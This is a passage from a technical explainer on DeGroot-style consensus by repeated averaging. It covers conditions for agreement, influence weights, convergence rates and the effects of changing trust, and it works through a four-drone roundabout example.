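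*Characterizing the process of reaching consensus for social systems* (2011) argues briefly that the column condition is necessary. If agent j starts at 1 and every other agent starts at 0, the views after t rounds are column j of V^t. If the agents reach consensus from every such start, the entries within each column approach a common number. Each row of V^t sums to 1, so these common numbers also sum to 1, and at least one of them is positive. Any column that approaches a positive number has no zeros from some round on.

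### DeGroot's statement and Berger's correction

DeGroot gave the column with no zeros only as a sufficient condition for consensus. His necessary and sufficient condition was that V^t approaches a matrix whose rows are all identical. In Abramson's restatement, a group reaches consensus if the distributions it started with all approach one limit. Identical rows are not necessary for that, because the two stubborn agents agree if both start at 12 m, even though their V^t always has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (Agaev and Chebotarev, 2011) credits DeGroot with a version that includes the words "for any initial opinions", which make the condition necessary as well as sufficient.

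Roger Berger published a correction in 1981, and later authors usually cite him for the result that the column condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It is also easier to use than DeGroot's condition because it concerns one finite power of V rather than a limit.

### Why the gap shrinks

It remains to show that a column with no zeros is enough. The proof must use the weight that agents give to the same agent, because the two agents who swap views have no such shared weight and never agree. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) gives a quick reason for agreement in a strongly connected, aperiodic network that doesn't use shared weight. Some agent with the lowest view listens to someone with a higher one, and some agent with the highest view listens to someone with a lower one, so the distance between the extremes decays. The two agents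 who swap views also listen to each other in this way, but their gap stays at 6 m forever.

At the roundabout, drones 1 and 2 have trust rows (0.75, 0.15, 0.10, 0) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10, 0). Both give at least 0.20 to drone 1, 0.15 to drone 2 and 0.10 to drone 3. These shared weights add up to 0.45, the overlap of the two rows, and contribute the same amount to both drones' new views. Even if one drone put its remaining 0.55 on the highest view in the group and the other put its 0.55 on the lowest, their new views would differ by only 0.55 times the gap between those two views.

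For any two agents i and h, the overlap is the sum of min(v_ij, v_hj) over all agents j. If α is the smallest overlap between any two rows, then

new gap ≤ (1 − α) × old gap.

The overlaps in the four-drone matrix are:

| Pair of drones | Shared weight on drones 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 | 0.55 |
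| 2 and 3 | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0 | 0.75 |

The smallest is 0.45, so each round leaves at most 55% of the gap. The drones' scores for w1 shrink exactly that slowly: they started with a gap of 0.4, and after one round the gap was 0.22. For w4 the gap fell from 0.7 to 0.13, much faster than the bound requires. (The second eigenvalue of V gives the long-run rate.)

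Many matrices that lead to consensus have two rows with no overlap at all, and then the bound for a single round is useless. Golub and Jackson give an example with three agents, none of whom has any self-trust. Agent 1 divides its trust equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. The rows of agents 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which share nothing. But three rounds of averaging with V are the same as one round with V³:

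| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second column has no zeros, and the smallest overlap is 0.5, so the gap at least halves every three rounds.

The same step works for any matrix that satisfies the column condition. If the smallest entry in the full column of V^k is δ, any two rows of V^k overlap by at least δ, and every k rounds shrink the gap to at most 1 − δ times its previous size, so it tends to zero. Since the highest view never rises and the lowest never falls, both approach the same limit, and so does every view between them. With some care, the argument extends to trust matrices that change from round to round.

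### Agents who copy each other

The two agents who swap views form one closed group, but their only cycle has length 2, so the group is periodic. A group can be aperiodic even if no agent trusts itself. In Golub and Jackson's three-agent example, the cycle between agents 1 and 2 has length 2 and the cycle from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 has length 3, so the group is aperiodic. If agent 3 copies agent 1 instead of agent 2, every cycle has an even length, so the group is periodic and agent 1 keeps exchanging views with the other two.

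Even then, some starting points lead to agreement. If agent 1 starts at 13 m and agents 2 and 3 start at 10 m and 16 m, agent 1's average is 13 m and the other two copy 13 m from agent 1, so all three agree after one round. They oscillate from most other starting points.

The oscillation is regular, and a running mean removes it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2021), in *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, prove that each agent's average view over time converges under a broad class of updating rules, including DeGroot's. The two agents who swap 10 m and 16 m each have a long-run average of 13 m. If there is only one closed group, all agents have the same long-run average, whether or not the group is periodic. The agents could then use their running means as a common description even though their current views never settle.

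A ring is a longer version of the swap. In a ring of four, agent 1 copies agent 2, agent 2 copies agent 3, agent 3 copies agent 4, and agent 4 copies agent 1. If they start at 10, 12, 14 and 16 m, the four values move around the ring and return to their starting places every four rounds, so the gap between the highest and lowest stays at 6 m. If agent 1 instead gives a weight of 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to agent 2, the ring has cycles of lengths 1 and 4, and all four agents converge to 12.4 m.

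Agent 1's reading counts twice as much as each of the others in that result. Agaev and Chebotarev (2011), in *A Cyclic Representation of Discrete Coordination Procedures*, show that an agent's influence in such a ring is inversely proportional to the weight it gives its neighbour, and that a ring with suitable self-trust can produce any set of positive influence weights. For example, to get influence in the ratio 45 : 36 : 10 : 10, the four agents can give their neighbours weights of 2/9, 5/18, 1 and 1, which leaves only the first two with any self-trust. For equal influence, every agent must give its neighbour the same weight, which must be below 1 because at 1 the views would circulate as before.

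Self-trust helps only if the agent who has it belongs to the closed group. If a third agent joins the two who swap 10 m and 16 m, and divides its trust equally between itself and agent 1, the cycle lengths in the whole network are 1 and 2, which have no common divisor above 1. But agents 1 and 2 place no trust in agent 3, so they go on swapping, and agent 3 ends up alternating between 12 m and 14 m. Yun and Croitoru's proposition about influence requires the whole trust network to be aperiodic, but agreement depends on whether the closed group is aperiodic.

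### An agent nobody listens to

Since no other drone listens to drone 4, drones 1, 2 and 3 form the only closed group. Each of them has some self-trust, so all four drones eventually agree, whatever their starting estimates.

Textbooks often give a stricter condition, that the network is aperiodic and strongly connected, meaning that every agent reaches every other. This is sufficient for consensus but not necessary, and the drones don't meet it. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) uses the stricter condition and illustrates it with two agents whose rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). It mistakenly calls this network strongly connected, although agent 1 gives agent 2 no weight. The agents still reach consensus. Agent 1 is a closed group by itself, and its self-trust makes the group aperiodic. If the agents start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, agent 1 stays at 0.3, while agent 2 moves to 0.36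 in the first round and gets closer to 0.3 in each later round.

### Two closed groups with listeners in between

The views can also settle without the agents agreeing. Agaev and Chebotarev's paper on the projection method has an example with seven agents. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form one closed group, and agents 4 and 5 form another. Agents 6 and 7 listen to each other and to members of the closed groups, but no member of either group listens to them.

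Each closed group reaches its own consensus. The influence weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the first group, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Agent 6 ends with about 73% of its weight on the first group's consensus, and agent 7 with about 36%. If the first group settles on 10 m and the second on 16 m, agent 6 settles at about 11.6 m and agent 7 at about 13.8 m. More rounds can't bring the seven agents any closer together, because neither group ever receives information from the other.

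All seven agree only if the two groups happen to settle on the same value, that is, if

0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.2x_3 = 0.4x_4 + 0.6x_5.

Readings of 10, 12 and 16 m in the first group and 15 and 10 m in the second satisfy this equation, since both sides equal 12. All seven agents then agree on 12 m, whatever views agents 6 and 7 started with. Each further closed group would add another equation. With noisy measurements, the starting views will almost never satisfy any of these equations exactly.

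Agaev and Chebotarev suggest replacing the starting views with the nearest set that satisfies the equations, measured by the sum of squared changes, and then running the usual rounds of averaging. For two stubborn agents at 10 m and 16 m, this moves both to 13 m. The method guarantees agreement as long as every closed group is aperiodic. But the adjustment uses the influence weights of all the closed groups, so somebody has to know the trust matrix. The stubborn agents also have to accept a change that their own trust rows rule out.

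### Checking a given matrix

The condition depends only on which weights are zero, so it can be checked without knowing the exact weights. In a graph with an arrow from i to j wherever v_ij is positive, the agents fall into groups whose members can all reach one another by following arrows. A group is closed if no arrow leads out of it. If there are two or more closed groups, agreement isn't guaranteed. If there is only one, a single member with some self-trust is enough to make it aperiodic.

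If no member of the closed group gives weight to its own estimate, we can find the group's period by choosing one member and counting the fewest arrows from it to each of the others. This count is each member's distance, and the chosen member's distance is 0. The period is the greatest common divisor of (distance of i) + 1 − (distance of j) over every arrow from i to j inside the group. In Golub and Jackson's aperiodic example, agent 1 has distance 0 and agents 2 and 3 have distance 1. Both arrows from agent 1 give 0, the arrow from 2 to 1 gives 2, and the arrow from 3 to 2 gives 1, so the period is 1 and the group is aperiodic. If agent 3 copies agent 1 instead, its arrow gives 2 and the period is 2. Both parts of the check take time roughly proportional to the number of arrows.

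To test how their method scales, Yun and Croitoru generate random trust matrices and keep a matrix V only if at least one of V, V², …, V^c has a column with no zeros, for some fixed number c. Every matrix they keep leads to consensus, but if c is too small, the test also rejects some matrices that lead to consensus.

How small is too small? Take the ring of four agents again, without self-trust, and let agent 4 divide its trust between agents 1 and 2. The closed group contains all four agents and has cycles of lengths 3 and 4, so agreement is certain. The second column is the first to lose its last zero. It takes seven rounds:

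| Power of V | Agents with a positive entry in column 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

With c = 6, the test would reject this matrix. In a ring of n agents with one such shortcut, the number of agents in the table's second column grows by one every n − 1 rounds. The first full column therefore appears in power n² − 3n + 3, which is 2,353 for 50 agents. No good matrix of the same size needs a higher power, so a test with c = n² − 3n + 3 is always correct.

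The test does not need to check every power. Once a column has no zeros, it has none in any later power, because each new entry is an average of the old entries in that column. The test can therefore square the matrix repeatedly until the power is large enough, which takes 12 squarings for 50 agents. Replacing every positive entry with 1 after each squaring prevents a computer from rounding a tiny weight to zero.

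The choice of c probably made little difference to Yun and Croitoru's results. They drew the matrix entries at random from 0 to the number of agents and rescaled each row. Almost every entry of such a matrix is positive, so V or V² will nearly always pass. A small c would do harm in sparse networks, where each agent knows only a few others.

### Pooling by other rules

The condition so far applies to linear averaging. Agents that hold probabilities can also pool them geometrically. Each agent raises each probability it receives to the power of the weight it gives the sender, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to 1. In 1993, Gustavo Gilardoni and Murray Clayton studied DeGroot's iteration with more general pooling rules.

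For a yes-or-no claim, if every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, geometric pooling is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same trust matrix. The agents therefore reach agreement from every such starting point under exactly the same condition on V as in linear averaging, but usually on a different probability. With the trust matrix from the two-agent distance example, starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 lead to a consensus of 0.77 by linear averaging and 0.81 by geometric pooling.

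In geometric pooling, a single score of zero makes the pooled score zero, however small its weight, because the scores are multiplied together. At the roundabout, w1, w2 and w4 each get a zero from at least one of drones 1, 2 and 3, and every drone listens to all three of those drones. If the drones pooled their scores geometrically, each would give w3 a score of 1 after a single round, instead of w3 leading w2 by 0.43 to 0.32.

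A zero can also prevent agreement in a network that satisfies the condition. Suppose drones 1, 2 and 3 give all four weightings positive scores, and drone 4 gives a zero only to w3. Drone 4 puts a weight of 0.1 on itself, so its score for w3 remains zero in every round. The other three put no weight on drone 4, so their scores for w3 stay positive. With linear averaging, drone 4 would have come to agree with them.

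Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider a much wider class of rules, which they call robust opinion aggregators. A rule belongs to this class if it meets three requirements. If all agents already agree, none changes its view. If some views rise and none fall, no agent's new view falls. If all views shift by the same amount, all the new views shift by that amount too. The class includes weighted averages, medians and trimmed means, which drop the most extreme views before averaging the rest.

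With a median, whether one agent affects another depends on the others' current views. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore use two networks. The strong network has an arrow from i to j if a change in j's view always changes i's next view, and the weak network has one if this happens in at least one situation. The agents always reach consensus if the strong network has a single closed group, every agent outside it has a path of arrows into it, and the group is aperiodic. Consensus from every starting point also requires the weak network to have a single closed group that is aperiodic. In DeGroot's model, an agent always reacts to anyone it gives positive weight, so the two networks are the same and the two results together give the exact condition for consensus.

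Well-connected agents that listen to different sets of agents can still never agree if they take the median of the views they hear instead of the average. Suppose three agents hold 10 m and three others hold 16 m. Each listens to the three in its own camp, including itself, and to two in the other camp. If they average the five views equally, the first camp moves to 12.4 m and the second to 13.6 m, so one round removes 80% of the gap. If each agent takes the median instead, the first camp gets the median of 10, 10, 10, 16 and 16, which is 10, and the second camp likewise stays at 16. The median protects a group from one broken sensor that reports 100 m because it ignores outlying views, but here it also makes each camp ignore the other.

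## Whose observations count, and how many rounds agreement takes

In the two-agent distance example, averaging never changed the sum 2x_1 + x_2, so the agents had to end at 12 m. Every trust matrix that leads to consensus has a sum like this. If the agents have shares π_1 to π_n that add up to 1, the sum is πx = π_1x_1 + … + π_nx_n. A round turns πx into πVx, so it leaves the sum unchanged for all possible views exactly when πV = π. With such shares, once all agents hold the same number c, the sum equals c. It also still equals its starting value, so c = πx(0) and the shares are the influence weights.

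We can derive the drones' weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 because each column of V gives one equation. The fourth column gives π_4 = 0.1π_4, so π_4 = 0. The third gives π_3 = 0.1π_1 + 0.1π_2 + 0.5π_3. Because π_1 + π_2 = 1 − π_3, this becomes 0.6π_3 = 0.1, so π_3 = 1/6. Similarly, the second column gives 0.45π_2 = 0.15, so π_2 = 1/3, which leaves 1/2 for drone 1.

In general, π_j = π_1v_1j + π_2v_2j + … + π_nv_nj. Agent j's influence is the trust it receives, with each agent's trust weighted by that agent's own influence. This definition is circular, but if there is only one closed group, exactly one set of shares satisfies it. Golub (2025) notes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that sociologists used scores of this kind to measure status long before anyone applied them to averaging.

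An agent's number of listeners can therefore be a misleading measure of its influence. In the aperiodic example of three agents without self-trust, agents 1 and 3 listen to agent 2 and only agent 2 listens to agent 1, yet agents 1 and 2 have equal influence, with π = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). This is because agent 2 is influential and gives agent 1 full weight.

An agent's influence weight π_j lies between the least and the most trust that any agent, itself included, places in it, because π_j is an average of the entries in column j. This gives a quick check on any calculated π. For drone 3, the limits are 0.10 and 0.50. *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound and uses DeGroot's rule to pool the predictions of machine-learning models. Each agent there decides how much to trust another agent's model by testing that model on its own data.

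### Equal influence and PageRank

All n agents have equal influence if the columns of V sum to 1 as well as the rows, which follows from substituting π_j = 1/n into πV = π. The agents need not trust each other equally. Any symmetric V meets the condition, so two agents can trust each other a great deal and a third only slightly, as long as the third trusts each of them exactly as much as they trust it.

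Agents can have unequal influence even when listening always goes both ways. In *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, Golub and Jackson (2008) consider this case, with each agent listening equally to all its neighbours. An agent's influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours, so an agent with six neighbours counts three times as much as an agent with two.

PageRank, the score that Google developed to rank web pages, comes from nearly the same equation. Each page is an agent that divides its trust equally among the pages it links to. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* calls π the PageRank vector, but PageRank adds damping, in which each page typically sends 85% of its trust along its links and spreads the other 15% evenly over all pages. Without damping, πV = π would have many solutions, because the web has many closed groups, such as sites that link only to themselves.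 The same damping would give the drones weights of 0.44, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.04, so drone 4 would have some weight even though no other drone listens to it. In Golub's more general version of such scores, the share that doesn't follow links represents status from outside the network, and its effect fades as that share shrinks.

### Who can force the result

Yun and Croitoru prove two propositions about influence. Under Proposition 2, if a network has a single closed group, every member of the group has positive influence and every agent outside it has none. The group places no trust in outsiders, so outsiders could get influence only from one another. But outsiders place some of their trust in the group, so some of their influence would pass into it and none would come back. Their total can therefore stay the same only if it is zero. Inside the group, influence passes along every arrow and reaches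 every member. The quality of an outsider's observations makes no difference, so drone 4's starting scores would not affect the consensus even if it had the only clear view of the crossing.

By Proposition 3, an agent with more than half of the influence can choose which weighting wins. If it puts its whole score on one weighting, that weighting has a consensus score above 1/2, and the other weightings share the rest. An agent with exactly half of the influence can guarantee at least a tie, which occurs if all the other influence goes to one other weighting.

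Drone 1 has a weight of exactly 1/2 and the opposing drones are split, so it can make w1 win outright. So can drones 2 and 3. The table shows the consensus scores when one drone puts its whole score on w1 and the others keep their starting scores.

| Drone that puts everything on w1 | Its influence | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Drone 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
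| Drone 2 | 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Drone 3 | 1/6 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

Drone 2 could make w4 win, with 0.38 against 0.27 for w3. Drone 3 could not, because the only other drone that supports w4 is drone 4, which has no influence, so w4 would score 0.17. An agent therefore needs to meet the threshold of one half if it knows nothing about the others' scores, but can often manage with much less if it knows them. An agent has this power only if the drones adopt the top weighting. If they blend the weightings instead, a drone with a sixth of the influence can move the blend at most a sixth of the way.

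### The second eigenvalue

The influence weights give the result but not the number of rounds. For that we need the eigenvalues of V. A number λ is an eigenvalue if there is a pattern of views y, not all zero, with Vy = λy, so that one round of averaging multiplies the whole pattern by λ. The drones' matrix has four:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern (drones 1, 2, 3, 4) | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
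| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | None |
| 0.55 | (1, −2, 1, 0) | Drone 2 against drones 1 and 3 |
| 0.40 | (1, 1, −5, −3) | Drones 3 and 4 against drones 1 and 2 |
| 0.10 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Drone 4 against the rest |

Any starting views are a mixture of these patterns. The scores for w1, which start at (0.4, 0, 0, 0), consist of 0.2 times the first pattern, 0.133 times the second and 0.067 times the third. After t rounds, drone 1's score for w1 is therefore

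0.2 + 0.133 × 0.55^t + 0.067 × 0.40^t.

For t = 1 this gives 0.30, as in the table of scores above. The first term is the consensus and the other two die out, the one with 0.55 last. The second eigenvalue, λ2, is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value after 1, and it sets the long-run speed. If disagreement shrinks by a factor |λ2| per round, it halves after h rounds, where |λ2|^h = 1/2, so

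h = ln 2 / (−ln |λ2|).

For the drones, h = 0.693/0.598, or about 1.2 rounds. Their gap on w1 after t rounds is exactly 0.4 × 0.55^t, which falls below 0.001 in round 11.

A lucky start can do better. Drones 1 and 2 both begin with a score of 0 for w4, so the mixture for w4 contains none of the 0.55 pattern, and in the long run its gap shrinks by a factor of 0.40 per round. If λ2 is negative or complex, the views swing back and forth while they converge. The two agents who swap views forever have λ2 = −1, so their halving time is infinite. (Some matrices have too few patterns to make up every starting point. Their disagreement can shrink more slowly at first, but the long-run rate is the same.)

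### Clusters and rings

Suppose a group has two equal camps, and every agent gives 90% of its weight to its own camp and 10% to the other. Once every agent in one camp holds the value a and every agent in the other holds b, the next round leaves a difference of (0.9a + 0.1b) − (0.1a + 0.9b) = 0.8(a − b) between the camps. At that rate, the difference halves every 3.1 rounds. If the agents give the other camp only 1% of their weight, halving takes 34 rounds, and at 0.1% it takes 346.

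Adding links does not speed up agreement if the proportions between types stay the same. Golub and Jackson describe an agent with nine friends of its own type and one of another. If it doubles its friends to eighteen and two, the other type still contributes 10% of its new view. For large random networks, they prove that λ2 depends almost entirely on how links divide between types, and the convergence times they computed on more than eighty high-school friendship networks fit the prediction well. Extra links do help a message spread, because they create shortcuts and a single link between types can carry it across. Golub and Jackson conclude that software that makes it easier to find similar people could speed up the spread of news but slow down agreement.

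A long ring is slow even though it has no camps. Let k agents stand in a ring, each giving a third of its weight to itself and a third to each neighbour. The slowest pattern is a single wave, high on one side of the ring and low on the other, with

λ2 = (1 + 2 cos(360°/k))/3 ≈ 1 − 13.2/k².

When views vary gradually around the ring, neighbours hold almost the same view, so averaging with them changes little. In a ring of k agents, the disagreement takes about 0.053k² rounds to halve, so doubling the number of agents quadruples the time.

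### Why more agents needed fewer rounds

Yun and Croitoru found the opposite in their timing experiment, where the computation needed fewer rounds as the number of agents grew. They generated random trust matrices for 50 to 2,000 agents in steps of 50 and raised each matrix to higher powers until no two entries in the same column differed by more than a set precision, either 10^-3 or 10^-5. They averaged five runs for each setting.

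The explanation lies in the matrices. Almost every entry is positive, so each agent listens to nearly everyone, and one round already brings every view close to the mean of the whole group. Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008), in *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices*, prove that λ2 falls as 1/√k for such matrices. For entries drawn evenly from an interval starting at 0, as here, its absolute value in large groups lies between about 0.58/√k and 1.15/√k, and their simulations point to the lower figure. Using that figure, we can compare the random matrices with the ring:

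| Agents | λ2, random matrix | Halving time (rounds) | λ2, ring | Halving time (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.28 | 0.9947 | 132 |
| 500 | 0.026 | 0.19 | 0.99995 | 13,200 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.999997 | 211,000 |

When the group grows by a factor of 40, from 50 to 2,000 agents, the random matrix's λ2 falls by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, and the ring's halving time rises by a factor of 40², or 1,600.

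We can also estimate how many rounds it should take to meet the stopping test. In V^t, an entry typically differs from its column's mean by about 0.58^t / k^((t+1)/2), and the largest difference within a column is several times that. With 50 agents, the process should stop after about 3 rounds at a precision of 10^-3 and after 5 at 10^-5. With 2,000 agents, it should stop after about 2 rounds at 10^-3 and 3 at 10^-5. These estimates fit the trend that Yun and Croitoru report.

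Part of the trend comes from the test. The entries in a row sum to 1, so with 2,000 agents they average 0.0005, which is below the coarser precision. This does little harm for dense random matrices. On a ring of 2,000 agents, however, the test would stop after about 211,000 rounds, when the slowest wave had only halved. If one half of the ring had started with a score of 1 and the other half with 0, the scores would still range from 0.18 to 0.82, because tiny differences in 2,000 weights can add up to a large difference in the result.

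Fewer rounds did not reduce computing time, which grew polynomially with the number of agents because multiplying large matrices takes a long time. Yun and Croitoru conclude that their framework scales to real applications, but the experiment supports this only for groups in which almost every agent hears every other. Drones that hear only nearby drones form a network closer to the ring.

### Exact agreement in finitely many rounds

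With a fixed trust matrix, the agents reach exact agreement in finitely many rounds from every starting point only if every eigenvalue other than 1 is zero. Otherwise, some pattern of disagreement shrinks in each round but never vanishes. *Consensus and Synchronization of Multi-agent Systems over Finite Fields* (2026) proves a corresponding condition for agents that calculate with a finite set of numbers.

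Delvenne, Carli and Zampieri (2007), in *Optimal strategies in the average consensus problem*, construct such a matrix for n^k agents who each listen to n agents. It produces the exact average in k rounds. With four agents and two rounds, agents 1 and 3 average the views of agents 1 and 2 in each round, while agents 2 and 4 average those of agents 3 and 4. Starting values of 10, 12, 14 and 16 m become 11, 15, 11 and 15 m, and then 13 m for everyone. No scheme with so few links can be faster, since after k rounds an agent's view can depend on at most n^k starting views. Delvenne and colleagues left open whether a fixed matrix can do this when the number of agents is not a power of n.

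If the weights may change between rounds, there are many more possibilities. The G method, which Păun extended and applied to DeGroot's model in 2025, merges the agents into larger and larger agreeing groups. In each round, the agents about to merge must all give the same total weight to any given existing group. In one of his examples, four agents start at 2, 4, 1 and 1. After two rounds, agents 1 and 2 both hold 1.344, and agents 3 and 4 both hold 1.313. In the third round, every agent gives a total of 1/4 to the first pair and 3/4 to the second, so all four hold 1.320. How an agent splits its 1/4 between agents 1 and 2 makes no difference, because they hold the same view. When eight agents sit at the corners of a cube, each averages with its neighbor along a different edge direction in each round, which produces agreement in pairs, then in fours, then among all eight.

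No such scheme can finish in fewer rounds than there are links between the two agents farthest apart, because information crosses only one link per round. But that many rounds isn't always enough. In *Graph diameter, eigenvalues, and minimum-time consensus*, Hendrickx, Jungers and colleagues (2012) give a network of ten agents, all within two links of each other, that can't average exactly in two rounds. On any connected network with two-way links, agents can reach the exact average by gathering their views at a central agent and sending the result back out.

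Hendrickx and colleagues also show how to remove one pattern of disagreement per round on many symmetric networks. Each agent computes its usual average, subtracts λ times its old view and divides by 1 − λ, using a different eigenvalue λ each round. A ring of 50 agents has 25 distinct eigenvalues besides 1, so it reaches the exact average in 25 rounds, whereas ordinary averaging takes 132 rounds to halve the disagreement. For the drones' scores for w1, a round with λ = 0.55 gives 0.18, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.27, and a second round with λ = 0.40 brings them all to 0.20. But in the first of these rounds drone 3 gives its own score a weight of −0.11, which is hard to interpret as trust. The method also requires knowing the eigenvalues.

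*On Distributed Average Consensus Algorithms* (Merched, 2025) proposes an exact method whose total number of additions grows only in proportion to the number of agents, N. Existing exact methods for two-way networks need on the order of KN² multiplications, where K is the number of distinct eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network.

Agents that remember their past values can keep their ordinary weights and calculate the value the averaging will converge to. *Distributed Optimization and Learning for Automated Stepsize Selection with Finite Time Coordination* (2025) describes how each agent can calculate the exact average from its own past values, provided that every agent can reach every other. In the two-agent distance example, agent 1 holds 10, then 11.2, then 11.68 m. Its steps are 1.2 and 0.48 m, so each step is 0.4 times the one before. If it knows that there are only two agents,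 it can add up all its steps after two rounds, including future ones, and get 10 + 1.2/(1 − 0.4) = 12 m. The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If agent 1 had recorded 11.7 m instead of 11.68 m, it would have got 12.06 m.

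## What one change to the trust matrix does

Suppose a drone revises its trust once, for instance because another drone's view has cleared, and trust then stays fixed. Call the old trust matrix V and the new one V′. Whether the drones are sure to agree under V′ depends only on which of its entries are zero, but the result they agree on also depends on how large the entries are, because these set the influence weights. A change in trust can therefore reverse the result even when the drones are still sure to agree.

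### Changes that cannot prevent agreement

Yun and Croitoru show in Proposition 1 that if V leads to consensus, so does any V′ that keeps every positive entry of V positive. Agents can therefore change the sizes of their positive weights and start to trust agents they used to ignore without preventing consensus.

The proof uses Berger's condition that some power V^k has a column with no zeros. If that is column j, every agent has a chain of exactly k arrows to j. V′ has every arrow that V has, so these chains remain, and column j of V′^k has no zeros either.

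The result also covers a change in the middle of the averaging, because V′ leads to consensus from every starting point, including the views held at the moment of the change. Repeated changes need a different argument. The proposition does not guarantee how fast the agents converge. If the two agents in the distance example cut the weights they give each other from 0.2 and 0.4 to one millionth each, they will still agree, but the gap will take about 347,000 rounds to halve.

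A change that keeps every positive entry of V positive preserves consensus, but some other changes do too. All four drones give drone 1 some weight, so drone 1's column in V has no zeros. As long as all four keep giving it some weight, they can set any of their other weights to zero and still reach consensus. For any other change, one has to check that V′ has only one closed group and that this group is aperiodic.

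### How one new link merges or dissolves closed groups

Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks*, study agents who can spend effort to make others trust them more. If agent j is persuaded to give agent i an extra share s of its trust, all of j's old weights shrink by the factor 1 − s. None of them becomes zero, so this can't break an existing consensus. It can create one where there were several closed groups:

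- If j is outside every closed group, or i and j belong to the same one, the closed groups stay as they are.
- If i and j belong to different closed groups, j's group stops being closed.
- If j belongs to a closed group and i to none, the result depends on whom i listens to. If i has a chain of trust to another closed group, j's group stops being closed. Otherwise i joins j's group, along with any outsiders that i can reach.

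Agaev and Chebotarev's seven agents included two closed groups, agents 1 to 3 and agents 4 and 5, which could settle on 10 m and 16 m respectively. If agent 4 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.001, all seven agents will eventually agree on 10 m, and the readings of agents 4 and 5 will have no influence.

In an example from Förster and colleagues, agents 1 and 2 have the same trust rows as the two agents in the distance example, and agent 3 trusts only itself. The three agents start at 10, 5 and −5. When agent 1 persuades agent 3 to place 72% of its trust in agent 1, all three are on course to agree on 8.33, which is two thirds of 10 plus one third of 5.

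### Four changes at the roundabout

The table shows what four changes would do to the drones' consensus scores. The influence weights refer to the drones' starting scores.

| Change | Influence of drones 1, 2, 3 and 4 | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167, 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| (a) Drone 1 moves 0.05 from itself to drone 4 | 0.458, 0.342, 0.175, 0.025 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
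| (b) Drone 1 trusts only itself | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| (c) Drone 1 trusts only itself after one round | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| (d) Drones 1 and 2 trust only themselves | No consensus | – | – | – | – |

In (a), drone 4 joins the closed group, and w3 still wins. The fourth column of the new matrix gives π′_4 = 0.05π′_1 + 0.1π′_4, so drone 4 has one eighteenth of drone 1's influence. Golub points out that a single link from a central agent can be enough to make another agent central. If the 0.05 had come from drone 3 instead of drone 1, drone 4's influence would have been only 0.009, not 0.025.

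In (b), two positive entries become zero, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply. The drones still reach consensus, because drone 1 is now a closed group by itself and the other drones all trust it. They adopt its starting scores, and w1 wins with 0.40. In (c), drone 1 makes the same change one round later, after it has taken in some of the others' scores, and w3 wins with 0.37.

In (d), drones 1 and 2 each form a closed group. Drone 3 settles where x_3 = 0.35x_1 + 0.15x_2 + 0.5x_3, which gives x_3 = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2. Drone 4 ends with about 57% of drone 1's view and 43% of drone 2's. Drone 1 puts w1 first, while the other three have a tie between w2 and w3. All four drones agree on w4, but only because drones 1 and 2 both started with a score of 0 for it.

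### Early and late changes

If the agents use V for τ rounds and then switch to V′, their views when they switch are V^τ x(0), so the consensus is π′V^τ x(0). The influence weights of the starting views are therefore π′V^τ. In (c), π′ is (1, 0, 0, 0) and τ is 1, so the weights are the first row of V.

As τ grows, every row of V^τ approaches π, so the consensus approaches the old one, whatever π′ is. The table shows the result if drone 1 stops listening after different numbers of rounds.

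| Rounds before the change | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

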